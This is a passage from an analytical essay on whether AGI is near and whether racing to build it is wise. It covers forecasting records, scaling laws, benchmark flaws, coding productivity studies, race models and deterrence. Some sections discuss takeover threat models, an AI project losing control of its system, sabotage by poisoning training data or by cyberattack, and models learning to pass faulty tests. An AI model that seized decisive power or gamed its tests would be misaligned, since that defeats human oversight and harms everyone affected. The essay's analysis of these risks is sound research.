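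Dario Amodei made a more specific forecast in March 2025, when he said that AI would be "writing 90% of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* calls this "definitively false" and estimates that AI was generating about 40% of code, and 20% to 25% of the code that companies put to use. In October 2025 Amodei said the 90% figure had come true inside Anthropic and at some of its customers. Outsiders couldn't check that claim, and it isn't what most people had taken his forecast to mean. He had also said in March that programmers would still have to decide what to build and how to design it, so an AI could write 90% of the code while doing much less than 90% of a programmer's job.

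### Whether the pattern is real

These cases suggest that people underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate effects on work. But the difference could be due to who made the predictions, since the two kinds came mostly from different people. Panels of forecasters made the benchmark predictions, while three company heads and a famous scientist made the four predictions about work.

The pattern has less support when the same people forecast both subjects. The AI Digest's respondents were about right on benchmarks but far too low on revenue. Todd reports that most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected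 no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd says they were right.

Revenue and usage aren't the same as output, because a company can buy a great deal of AI before it produces anything more. The AI Digest's respondents overestimated one social effect, public concern, and *AI 2027* overestimated how much AI was speeding up research. Still, panels haven't generally expected too much from AI at work. It is mainly executives and enthusiasts who have, and they have also overestimated its capabilities. The programmer Victor Taelin, for instance, offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025.

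The choice of questions also shapes the record. Researchers design benchmarks that current models fail, so scores start near zero. A forecaster who predicted a score of 12.7% on MATH could be at most 12.7 points too high but as much as 87.3 points too low. This makes the underestimates look dramatic, but it doesn't explain why they were so frequent, because a good median forecast should be too low only half the time.

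Part of the explanation is that scores accelerate when they are low, which Todd admits he hadn't appreciated. Suppose a model answers 2% of questions correctly, and its ratio of right to wrong answers doubles every three months. Its score then goes from 2% to 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40% and 57%. Someone who saw the first gain of two points and expected the same every quarter would predict 14% after eighteen months.

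The AI questions were also far from independent. MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the olympiad all depended on the same advances in language models, so a forecaster who missed those advances would be wrong about all four. Progress on the one robustness benchmark in Steinhardt's tournament was slower than expected, and forecasters might have looked too optimistic in a tournament full of questions about robots and robustness. The selection of predictions about work is biased in the opposite direction, because the four predictions are famous for having failed and people rarely collect the unremarkable ones that came true.

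People who choose their own questions can also influence their scores by choosing how safe their predictions are. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It deserves credit for publishing the misses, but how good a 48% hit rate is depends on how bold the predictions were, which is hard to tell without probabilities.

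According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to match top human forecasters in 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it in one or two. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 the Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity on its own test. Cowen was right about the test, and perhaps about the underlying ability too. The article's author, who works with an AI forecasting company, now finds AI hard to beat. But on questions taken from prediction markets, the test shows forecasters the market price, and *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested, human or AI, had clearly beaten that price. A program could therefore do well by copying it.

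The record supports a narrower pattern than the original one. From 2021 to 2025, most forecasters who weren't already expecting rapid progress underestimated how fast language models would improve on tests of knowledge, mathematics and code. Several prominent people who had seen such improvements underestimated how long it would take to turn them into systems that could do a whole job. Todd suggests that anyone who took what AI company leaders promised in six months, and expected it in six to 18, would have done well. This rule is generous because it counts a threefold delay as a success, and Musk's robotaxi predictions would still have been wrong under it. Given this record, when the argument for racing relies on forecasts, a claim about next year's test scores deserves more trust than a claim about next year's economy, even if the same executive makes both.

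### What short-range accuracy says about AGI

So far, people's accuracy in predicting benchmarks doesn't help in choosing between their dates for AGI. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with how much long-term risk a participant saw from AI or anything else. That comparison covered views about catastrophe, not AGI dates. In the AI Digest survey, which did test dates, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as the rest. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance.

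People who predict very different dates for AGI can agree about benchmarks. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree largely about how well benchmark scores measure progress towards AGI. If both predict a score of 80% on a coding test and the result is 80%, neither has a reason to change his mind about when AGI will arrive.

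Scores on a few dozen questions also can't separate skill from luck very well, particularly when one advance decides several of them. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. More will resolve in 2030, including one from the 2022 tournament on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he has, the experts will look like much better judges, but if he hasn't, the result will barely distinguish the two groups, since they gave that outcome 91% and 99%.

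## Whether present methods support a near date

Track records can't show when AGI will arrive, but evidence about the methods might. The third premise of the racing argument is that bigger models, more data, more computing power and routine refinements will be enough to produce AGI. Sarma and colleagues ask separately whether the present trend will continue and whether it leads to AGI at all. Performance could keep improving for decades without amounting to general intelligence.

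### What a scaling law predicts

A language model learns by guessing the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous amount of text. Its error at this task, called the loss, falls in a regular way as the model and its training grow. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues including Dario Amodei, described the loss as a power of the computation used, with an exponent of about 0.05. By that rule, ten times as much computation cuts the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about 600,000 times as much.

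Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, separated the effects of model size and data:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because nobody can be sure what a writer will put next. The second term is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra error from its limited training. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

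They then trained a model called Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With slightly more precise constants, which *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) recovered from the paper's source files, the formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.92. With ten times as many parameters and tokens, which takes about 100 times the computation, the loss would be 1.81.

The loss, L, is a logarithm, so e^(−L) is the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token (a geometric mean). That probability would rise from 14.6% to 16.4%, and no model could exceed 18.4%. Sarma and colleagues report that the computation used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year, so a hundredfold increase takes about three years.

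A gain of less than two points is almost no evidence of whether the larger model could run a payroll department. The formula averages over all tokens, so the gain might be trivial or very important, depending on which tokens it comes from. Most tokens are either easy to guess or arbitrary, but the last digit of a long multiplication is a single token that a model can reliably predict only if it can multiply.

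Chinchilla shows that a model can get better at predicting text without improving in every subject. It used about as much training computation as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. It predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large test collection, and it scored 67.6% on the MMLU exams against Gopher's 60%. But it did worse in four of the 57 subjects, including college mathematics, where it scored 32% against Gopher's 37%.

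Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked for such exceptions systematically. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement as loss fell. On the others, performance got worse, went up and down, jumped suddenly, was very noisy or showed no trend. The trend also depended on details of the experiment. On one test of common sense, performance rose and fell in one study and improved smoothly in another that used some of the same training data.

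The irregular link between loss and ability may come partly from comparing models that learnt from different text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes research in which loss did correspond to ability across models of different sizes and designs, as long as they all trained on the same data. But developers change their data between generations, so they can't hold it fixed when predicting what a future model will do. Much recent progress has also come from a later stage of training, in which models practise on problems with checkable answers, and the formula doesn't cover that stage.

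Extrapolating the loss itself is less certain than the formula implies. When *Chinchilla Scaling* refitted the formula to 240 data points, it estimated B at about 2,085 instead of 410.7, with a wide margin of error. Different constants can fit the same small models but give different predictions for much larger ones. Data could also run short. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 10 trillion parameters should train on about 216 trillion tokens, more than 150 times as many as Chinchilla used. Optimists expect AI-generated text to fill the gap.

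Scaling laws make a near date for AGI somewhat more likely, because they give developers a reason to expect returns from the next, more expensive model. But nobody can derive the date from them, because no value of the loss, L, corresponds to AGI.

### What the sceptics said, and when

Gary Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. Less than four months later, Google reported the MATH score that astonished forecasters. If Marcus meant the title as a prediction that progress would soon stall, he was wrong.

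Yann LeCun's objection from June 2022 is harder to test. As Sarma and colleagues summarise it, programs that produce text one token at a time can't reach human-level intelligence because they can't plan, have no senses to connect words to objects, and lack a world model, an internal picture of how things work that predicts what an action would do. LeCun proposes systems that learn abstract representations by observing the world, without having to predict each token. Emily Bender and colleagues made a related point in 2021, when they called language models "stochastic parrots" that produce fluent text without understanding it.

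LeCun disagrees with the optimists more about the method than about the date. In October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", and added that it could take much longer. A decade from then is 2034, only two years after Metaculus's recent median for general AI. Someone can accept his criticism of language models and still expect AGI fairly soon, if researchers find the missing method quickly.

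In March 2025, AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, published a report on the future of the field that included a survey of 475 people (AAAI, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The 24 researchers on the society's panel named weaknesses including long-term planning, continual learning, causal reasoning and memory of particular events.

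Some of these weaknesses have since shrunk. Models can now complete software tasks that take a person many hours, which requires at least some planning. Memory has improved less. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories later in 2025, and Astra still depended heavily on software that preserved its reasoning. The survey is more than eighteen months old, and most of the respondents' evidence predates the models that led forecasters to change their views in 2026.

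The phrase "current approaches" is also a problem because its meaning changes. In 2022 it mostly meant training ever larger models to predict text. By 2026 it included practice on checkable problems, long private reasoning, and software that manages a model's memory and tools. A researcher who doubted that the 2022 methods would produce AGI may be right even if the 2026 methods do. But an advocate of racing can't count each new invention as a present method and then claim that present methods were always going to be enough. If AGI needs two more advances as large as reasoning models, the date depends on how long those advances take, which scaling laws don't predict.

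The survey is a reason to think scaling alone is less likely to produce AGI soon. It is a weaker reason to doubt a near date, because respondents were judging that method and developers can use others.

### Tests that were supposed to last

The sceptics' case looks weakest against results on tests that researchers designed to be hard for AI. In May 2025 leading models scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2, the second set of Chollet's abstract puzzles. By September 2026 the top score was 95%, although that figure comes from the model's developer. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, the best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026.

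The FrontierMath scores aren't exactly comparable. The first was on 50 problems and the second on a corrected set of 43, which Epoch AI released in June 2026 after finding errors throughout the benchmark. But correcting some questions can't account for a rise of more than 90 points.

How far results like these should move a forecast depends on how surprising they would be if AGI were still distant. Suppose someone gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030. She thinks that these scores were 90% likely if AGI is that close, and 60% likely if it isn't, since a narrower system could also have achieved them. Her new probability is:

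(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 39%

That is a real but not dramatic increase. A sceptic who had said that no language model would ever solve such puzzles should change his mind more, because he gave the result a much lower probability. Someone who said before the scores came in that the tests were narrow has less to explain.

### How a high score can mislead

A model's training data may include the questions it is tested on, because developers train on much of the internet, where test questions are published, often with their answers. This contamination lets a model reproduce a solution that it couldn't have worked out. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark, and reported that leading models' training data included some of its problems.

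The same audit also found faulty tasks, which can lower scores. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems, choosing those that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A programmer who solved every problem correctly might therefore score only 84%. A higher score could mean that a model had learnt to satisfy the faulty tests, which doesn't help anyone fix real software. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well, and Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" in September.

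Even when a test's questions are private and its answers are correct, developers can tune a model to that type of test. A company could generate thousands of puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI-2 and train on them without seeing the real ones. Sarma and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. The model gains real skill this way, but that skill may not extend to problems that look different.

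A test also becomes less informative as AI gets better at it. Scores on MMLU rose from about 44% in 2020 to more than 86% in 2024, close to the roughly 90% that experts score, after which the test could hardly distinguish between leading models. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often become saturated in this way within two years. A saturated benchmark shows that AI has passed a certain level but not by how much, so it can't show how far AI still has to go.

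These faults weaken the evidence that benchmark gains provide for a near date, but they don't eliminate it. A few leaked questions can't raise a score from 3% to 95%, and scores have improved on many tests with different flaws. The larger doubt is whether the tests measure the skills that limit what AI can do in a job.

### Programmers at work

Software is the best place to check, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each task. When allowed AI, they mostly used Anthropic models that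 were among the best available between February and June 2025.

Tasks took the programmers 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%.

This result may not apply to today's AI, because the programmers knew their projects extremely well, the projects had strict standards, and the models are now old. Becker and colleagues warned that it didn't show that AI was useless elsewhere or that later models wouldn't help. METR (2025) considered it a more robust lesson that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. That lesson still matters because the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported is such an estimate.

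METR (2026) tried to repeat the measurement with newer tools. Starting in August 2025, 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, submitted more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time spent on tasks by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones, but both margins of error include zero.

METR doesn't trust these figures, because too many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks the real benefit is probably larger than its estimate, but it can't say by how much. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer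 productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analyst got a speed-up of 20% by choosing assumptions that favoured a large effect.

A longer study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), followed a whole medium-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests (packages of changes that a programmer submits for inclusion in the product). The study analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 programmers from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly number per active programmer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09.

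AI did not cause all of that increase. The study's main estimate compares each programmer's output before and after adopting AI, while allowing for changes that affected the whole company in the same month. It puts the gain at 1.46 times. Two stricter methods give smaller and statistically uncertain gains, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The study did not randomly assign programmers to use AI, so the true figure remains unclear. The company paid for unlimited AI tools and encouraged people to experiment with them, so most firms would probably gain less.

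The engineers don't seem to have inflated their number of pull requests by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But each reviewer had to handle twice as many pull requests, and the share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%. The share of code changes that engineers later reversed didn't rise, which is reassuring, but this measure would miss slower kinds of damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

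By the end of the study, the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, the share Amodei had predicted for code. But output per programmer had risen by far less than it would have if AI had taken over 90% of the job. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of how much faster the work gets done.

### From code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used records from more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They matched each programmer who adopted AI with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, and measured the change at successive stages of production. These are their estimates for people who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone:

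| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues found that coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%. In the four large app marketplaces they examined, the number of new apps grew moderately, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't grow in any of them.

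Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. A value of zero would mean that the two had to come in fixed proportions, like bicycles and riders. A simplified version with one AI stage, one human stage and equal weights is:

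output = (½ × a⁻³ + ½ × h⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here a is the amount of AI-written code, h is the amount of human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling a raises output by 21%. Unlimited AI-written code raises output by only 26%, because people still have to deal with the code.

The study leaves out software that companies build for their own use, which may account for much of the benefit. However, *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) is consistent with its findings. It estimates that AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the US, and that this had raised programmers' quarterly output by 3.6%.

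These studies lower the probability that AI will soon do most economically valuable work, since people still limit what it adds even in programming, its best field. They are weaker evidence against a near date for AGI defined as a capability. A system that could write, review, test and release software would remove the need for the human stage, and the gains could then rise quickly. We would expect slow growth in output today whether AI was about to take over the remaining stages or would be stuck at them for twenty years.

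### AI that does AI research

Developers' best reason to expect AGI soon is that AI may remove these limits in AI research first. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic produced these figures itself and used its own models to rate the work. It also reported finding no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

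The two findings are compatible. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Doubling the pace this way would require Claude to do half the work instantly. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that it doesn't lead, or smaller, because experiments, however quickly they are designed, have to wait for chips.

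METR's October assessment, which greatly shifted the AI Futures Project's forecasts, was more favourable to a near date. However, its estimate of a doubled pace was uncertain, and one fast month would not amount to a sustained doubling. The assessment is more independent than Anthropic's index, although METR also relied on evidence that Anthropic supplied.

A small outside test had less favorable results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail, but they suggest that an agent can lead a piece of research without producing work that experts accept. Anthropic's index measures whether agents can lead research.

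For the feedback to sustain itself, each improvement in AI has to speed up research enough to outweigh the extra work the next one needs. Suppose one advance takes ten months, and the next of the same size needs 20% more work. If the first advance makes research 10% faster, the second takes 10.9 months (10 × 1.2 ÷ 1.1), and progress slows unless developers add more people or chips. If it makes research 30% faster, the second takes 9.2 months, and progress accelerates even without these additions. AI can therefore help researchers a great deal without making progress self-sustaining.

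Developers have also been adding chips and money, so it is hard to tell how much of the speed comes from AI. Nothing published shows that progress would keep accelerating if those additions stopped. Even so, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, after discounting it for who did the measuring, is a good reason to give more probability to dates in the next few years. The rise also widens the range of plausible dates, because forecasters now have to allow for a feedback loop that may start soon or not for a long time.

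### How quickly capable AI spreads

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy slowly, because a technology spreads only as fast as people and institutions can change. Their argument is compatible with all of these technical advances. In discussing it, Sarma and colleagues list the obstacles: the time needed to build factories and robots, regulation, opposition from workers and the public, and the cost of reorganising a business. Reorganising can produce a "J-curve", in which productivity dips while a firm retrains its staff and redesigns its work, then rises.

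This argument is about deployment and social change, so it has little direct bearing on forecasts of capability, such as those for HLMI. Slow adoption could still delay capability, because developers need revenue from customers to buy the next generation of chips. That revenue has grown faster than forecasters expected, so there is little sign of such a delay yet.

Investors' willingness to spend is weaker evidence for a near date than it looks. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies investing the most often make the boldest forecasts, and that each may be spending mainly because it fears being overtaken. If so, the spending is evidence that companies believe in the race, and using it to prove that AGI is near would be circular.

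The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a capable enough AI can help with its own deployment. If it can use a computer like a remote worker, it could learn a firm's software and write whatever connections are missing. In a small example from the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84% when people couldn't keep up with reviewing AI-written code.

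That reply is persuasive for computer work in which mistakes are easy to reverse. An AI can draft an application for a medical licence, but it can't make the regulator approve it, and a hospital may want years of evidence before it relies on the system. Even inside that enthusiastic software company, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code projects started since 2022 and by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. Most of the world's work takes place in organisations that resemble the older projects, so the arrival of capable AI isn't enough by itself to support a forecast of rapid economic change.

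## Why arriving first is thought to matter

The racing argument's fourth premise is that being first to build AGI lets a developer win before its AI has spread at all. If so, the slow spread of AI through hospitals and old software projects would matter less. Such a victory is usually called a "decisive strategic advantage", a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

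### How a small lead could become decisive

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought human survival depended on building such a machine early.

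According to Bostrom, whether the leading project can dominate its rivals depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, compared with how far ahead of the next project the leader is. If the transition takes a week and the lead is six months, the leader finishes before any rival starts. If the transition takes ten years, several projects will be going through it at once, and none is likely to dominate.

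Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, quantified the argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he estimates that a developer with human-level AI could run the equivalent of 100 million researchers, who would make ten years of progress on algorithms in one year or less. He expects research to go ten times faster, rather than a million times, because they would have to share a limited supply of chips for experiments. He accepts that the last part of a researcher's job might take a couple of years longer to automate.

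Suppose two developers are three months apart, and each speeds up tenfold on the day AI takes over its research. In the three months before the follower reaches that point, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in two and a half years at the old pace. Both then move at the new speed, and the leader's AI stays better by two and a half years of ordinary progress. Because the follower is still three months behind, the leader has to use its better AI to stop the follower or pull further away if it wants to stay ahead for good.

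In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner says a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive militarily as the coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War of 1991. The coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and it lost 292 people while killing at least 20,000. He thinks a lead of a few months might be enough if AI improved very fast. He also thinks the leader could disarm even a nuclear power by finding its submarines, sabotaging its launchers and shooting down its missiles.

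The claim about nuclear weapons is crucial, because a country that can still retaliate with them isn't at anyone's mercy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes a "strategic monopoly", which would overcome nuclear deterrence, from "subnuclear dominance", which would leave it in place. A cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure would be an example of the second. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could easily defeat the countermeasures that nuclear powers would take.

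The Gulf War comparison also leaves out the step of turning better designs into usable weapons. The coalition had already built its better weapons and trained people to use them, whereas an AI developer with a three-month lead would have only the designs. Aschenbrenner replies that hacking and small numbers of drones might be enough before any wider build-up. But even an enormous advantage may go unused. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet it neither took over the world nor stopped the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

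### A race between two teams

Whether or not building AI first gives a decisive advantage, competing to do so may make AI more dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) study this with a simple mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. That team's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

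A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the difference D. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about s − D, so that is what competing is worth to it. If the rival stays behind, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s, which is worth s × (1 − e) to the rival. The rival therefore prefers to compete when:

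s − D > s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > D ÷ e

The leader can afford safety of at most D/e, or complete safety if D/e is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, with Δ for the lead. For a lead of 0.2, it produces these results:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Rival's payoff if it stays behind | Rival's payoff if it overtakes | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
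| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 50% |

The rival's two payoffs are equal in each row, which confirms that the leader can't raise its safety any further without prompting the rival to compete. If the leader in the second row raised its safety to 0.7, for example, the rival would get 0.5 by overtaking but only 0.42 by staying behind.

Amodei's rule that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China matches the first row, where the leader's safety equals its lead. With an enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety can be two and a half times its lead, because the rival would have to take too big a risk to overtake it. This extra safety is possible only if the rival understands the risk and also fears a disaster.

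The percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody can measure a real lead or enmity in these units. But people do accept much higher risks when they fear losing. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They worry that officials in an AI race would accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control.

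### More teams and more information

To compare different kinds of race, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu). When μ is high, skill mostly decides who wins, and when it is low, cutting safety does. With μ = 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
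| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous here because each has less chance of winning safely. Information about the teams' positions can also be dangerous, because a team that sees a rival just behind it knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race. A team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to take that risk.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more information increases the danger, but this does not hold for every case in their model. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if both teams know both capabilities. Adding teams can also make the race slightly safer. If teams know only their own capabilities, enmity is 0.5 and μ is 4, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%. The risk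 falls because only weak teams cut safety in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

The model treats safety only as something that slows a team down, which leaves out some reasons for caution. Customers may prefer AI that behaves reliably, and an accident could set a developer back by months. The model also ends when one team wins, so it assumes much of the fourth premise, which still needs to be proved.

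### How beliefs about AGI affect the race

Real teams have to estimate the model's quantities, so their beliefs about AGI affect how much risk they take. If AGI is like electricity, a country that gets it second loses some profit and prestige, and enmity in the model's sense is low. If AGI lets the winner rule the world, coming second could mean losing everything, and enmity is close to 1. Persuading governments that winning would be decisive therefore makes the race more dangerous, even if the technology stays the same.

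The expected date of AGI also matters. A company that thinks AGI is thirty years away gains little by skipping a two-month safety test, but one that expects it next spring may think those two months will decide the race. A forecast that AGI is near can therefore lead to less testing, even if the forecaster meant it as a warning.

A mistaken belief about the rival can be just as dangerous as a true one. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 0.4, so it could keep its safety level at 0.5. If its intelligence service wrongly reports a lead of only 0.1, the leader cuts safety to 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%, although the rival has done nothing. The chance of disaster depends on the precautions the winner takes, whether or not the threat that led it to cut them was real.

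This kind of mistake has happened before. American and British scientists urged their governments to build an atomic bomb because they feared Germany would get one first, but by 1942 Germany had given up on building one during the war. AI may be even easier to misjudge. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capabilities are harder to count than planes and missiles, so two countries could each believe they were ahead. They add that fear of a disarming first strike could make a government quick to attack in a crisis, even if no such strike was possible.

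### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant the main assumptions behind the case for racing, which are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. They argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

If a government expects a rival's project to put it permanently at the rival's mercy, it has good reason to attack the project before it is finished. It might instead steal the research and catch up. Better security would make theft harder but leave the government with fewer alternatives to an attack. A project that survived this stage could still lose control of its AI, because the advantage would be decisive only if AI improved extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. If the project did keep control, the few people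 in charge of the AI would have the same overwhelming power over their own country, so the United States could cease to be a democracy even if it won the race.

An advocate of racing can reply that China will build superintelligence anyway. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which this reply works. The US thinks there is a 10% chance that it will lose control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the US doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. But it would not build if an agreement with inspections reduced the chance of a Chinese project to 5%.

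Whether such an agreement could hold depends on what each side would gain by breaking it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think the two countries are in a "trust dilemma", where each would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In their illustration, both get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the other country holds back, the expected payoffs are:

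holding back = 10p

racing = 2p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + p

Holding back is better when p is above 1/9, or about 11%. On these numbers, even quite unreliable inspections could be enough to prevent a race.

The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. A government confident of controlling its AI and avoiding a war might value a solo victory at 9.5, and would then hold back only if p was above 67%. If it valued victory at more than 10, it would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and no assurance would persuade it to hold back. Aschenbrenner seems to see the situation this way. He thinks any treaty would be very unstable because breaking it would be so tempting.

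Even if every government is selfish, they may disagree about whether to race because they disagree about how good winning would be. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. For that to work, the leaders themselves, and not only researchers, have to believe that winning would be dangerous.

### Deterrence by sabotage

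Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any project that comes close to a strategic monopoly. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival would start by spying. It might then bribe an employee or secretly corrupt the training data, so that the finished model performed badly. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centre.

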